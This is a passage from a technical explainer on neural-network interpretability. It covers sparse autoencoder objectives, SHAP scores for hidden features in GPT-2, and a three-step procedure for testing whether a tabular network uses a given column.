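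The autoencoder's objective is a further problem, because step 2 rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the output depends on the reconstructed information. In the version of the worked network where $w_2$ stays at $(3, -3, -0.3)$, the irrelevant input $x_2$ accounts for 96% of the hidden layer's variance. An autoencoder with too few features would reduce its error most by describing $x_2$, even if it then described $x_1$ less accurately.

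*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes the same weakness in language models and proposes training the autoencoder to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. Good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. In tests on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one common design recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features despite reconstructing the data well.

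In XNNTab, the final weights $W'$ help to identify features that the output ignores. A feature that points along $w_2$ would get a weight of zero in the worked network, since $v \cdot w_2 = 0$. But the size of a single weight is not enough, for three reasons:

- With two classes, only the difference between a feature's two weights matters. Weights of 2 and 2 raise both class scores equally and leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.
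- A large weight has little effect if the feature's activation hardly varies.
- Two overlapping features, such as "unmarried and under 37" and "unmarried and under 34", could have opposite weights that mostly cancel.

A better measure is how much the predicted probability changes when a feature, or a group of overlapping features, is set to its average. The result applies to XNNTab but not to the original perceptron, because step 3 retrains the output weights.

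### Shapley values for hidden features

Researchers can also apply importance scores to hidden features instead of columns. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such scores with the effects of changing the features. They split one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, into 32,768 features and trained probes to use these to predict whether a movie review was positive. They then used SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for computing Shapley values, to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.

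One experiment measured causal effects by increasing one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recording how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score for a nonlinear probe had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of its effect. The scores did not reliably predict whether the effect was positive or negative. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much more closely with one another than SHAP did with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that they had identified the features that caused the preference.

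The researchers measured the effects on GPT-2's own output, so the results do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The probe may use different features from GPT-2, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. This mismatch cannot arise in XNNTab, because its features feed directly into its output. Its class scores are also linear in the features, so interventional Shapley values match the effect of setting a feature to its average.

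Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added an emotional clause, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from the others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted an emotional word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that the deleted word's features are no longer active in the edited sentence, so SHAP assigns them little importance.

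### A procedure for a table

For a column that the network receives, changing the input is the best first test. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) notes that removal can often be simulated this way in tabular data, which avoids having to find the column in a hidden layer. The full procedure is:

1. **Change the column.** On held-out rows, replace each value with one from another row that is similar in the other columns, to avoid impossible combinations. Record how far the predictions move, whether or not they get worse.
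2. **Probe the hidden layer.** Fit a linear probe and compare its score with the raw-input baseline and with the untrained baseline, using several random initialisations.
3. **Remove the column from the layer.** Subtract the part of each activation that the column predicts, check with a new probe that the column is no longer readable, and run the rest of the network. Compare the change in the predictions with the effect of removing random directions, using as many directions and a change of similar size.

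The removal formula works for a numeric column. For a categorical column, the researcher subtracts from each row's activations the difference between the average activations for that row's category and the overall average. The table shows how to read the results.

| Changing the column moves the predictions | A linear probe can read it | Removing it from the layer moves the predictions | Most likely explanation |
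|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The output uses the column. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The column may be a suppressor, later layers may use a nonlinear trace, or a copy may bypass the layer. |
| Yes | No | Nothing to remove | The output uses the column in combination with others, as with the XOR of two coin flips. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Removal damaged information about a correlated column. |
| No | Yes | No | The column is encoded but unused. |
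| No | No | Nothing to remove | There is no sign that the layer encodes the column or that the output uses it. |

If the first and third tests disagree, the researcher can repeat the removal while accounting for the other columns, by regressing each activation on all the columns together and subtracting only the tested column's term. In a linear network, this gives the same prediction as setting that column to its average in the input. Removing the order amount then has no effect, and removing the waiting time raises the squared error from 0 to 1, as it should.

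The first test is impossible for an attribute that the network never received, such as a patient's sex. If removing the layer's encoding of sex changes the predictions, then the predictions depend on information associated with sex. The matched comparison of patients described earlier is still needed to determine whether that information is a legitimate sign of illness.
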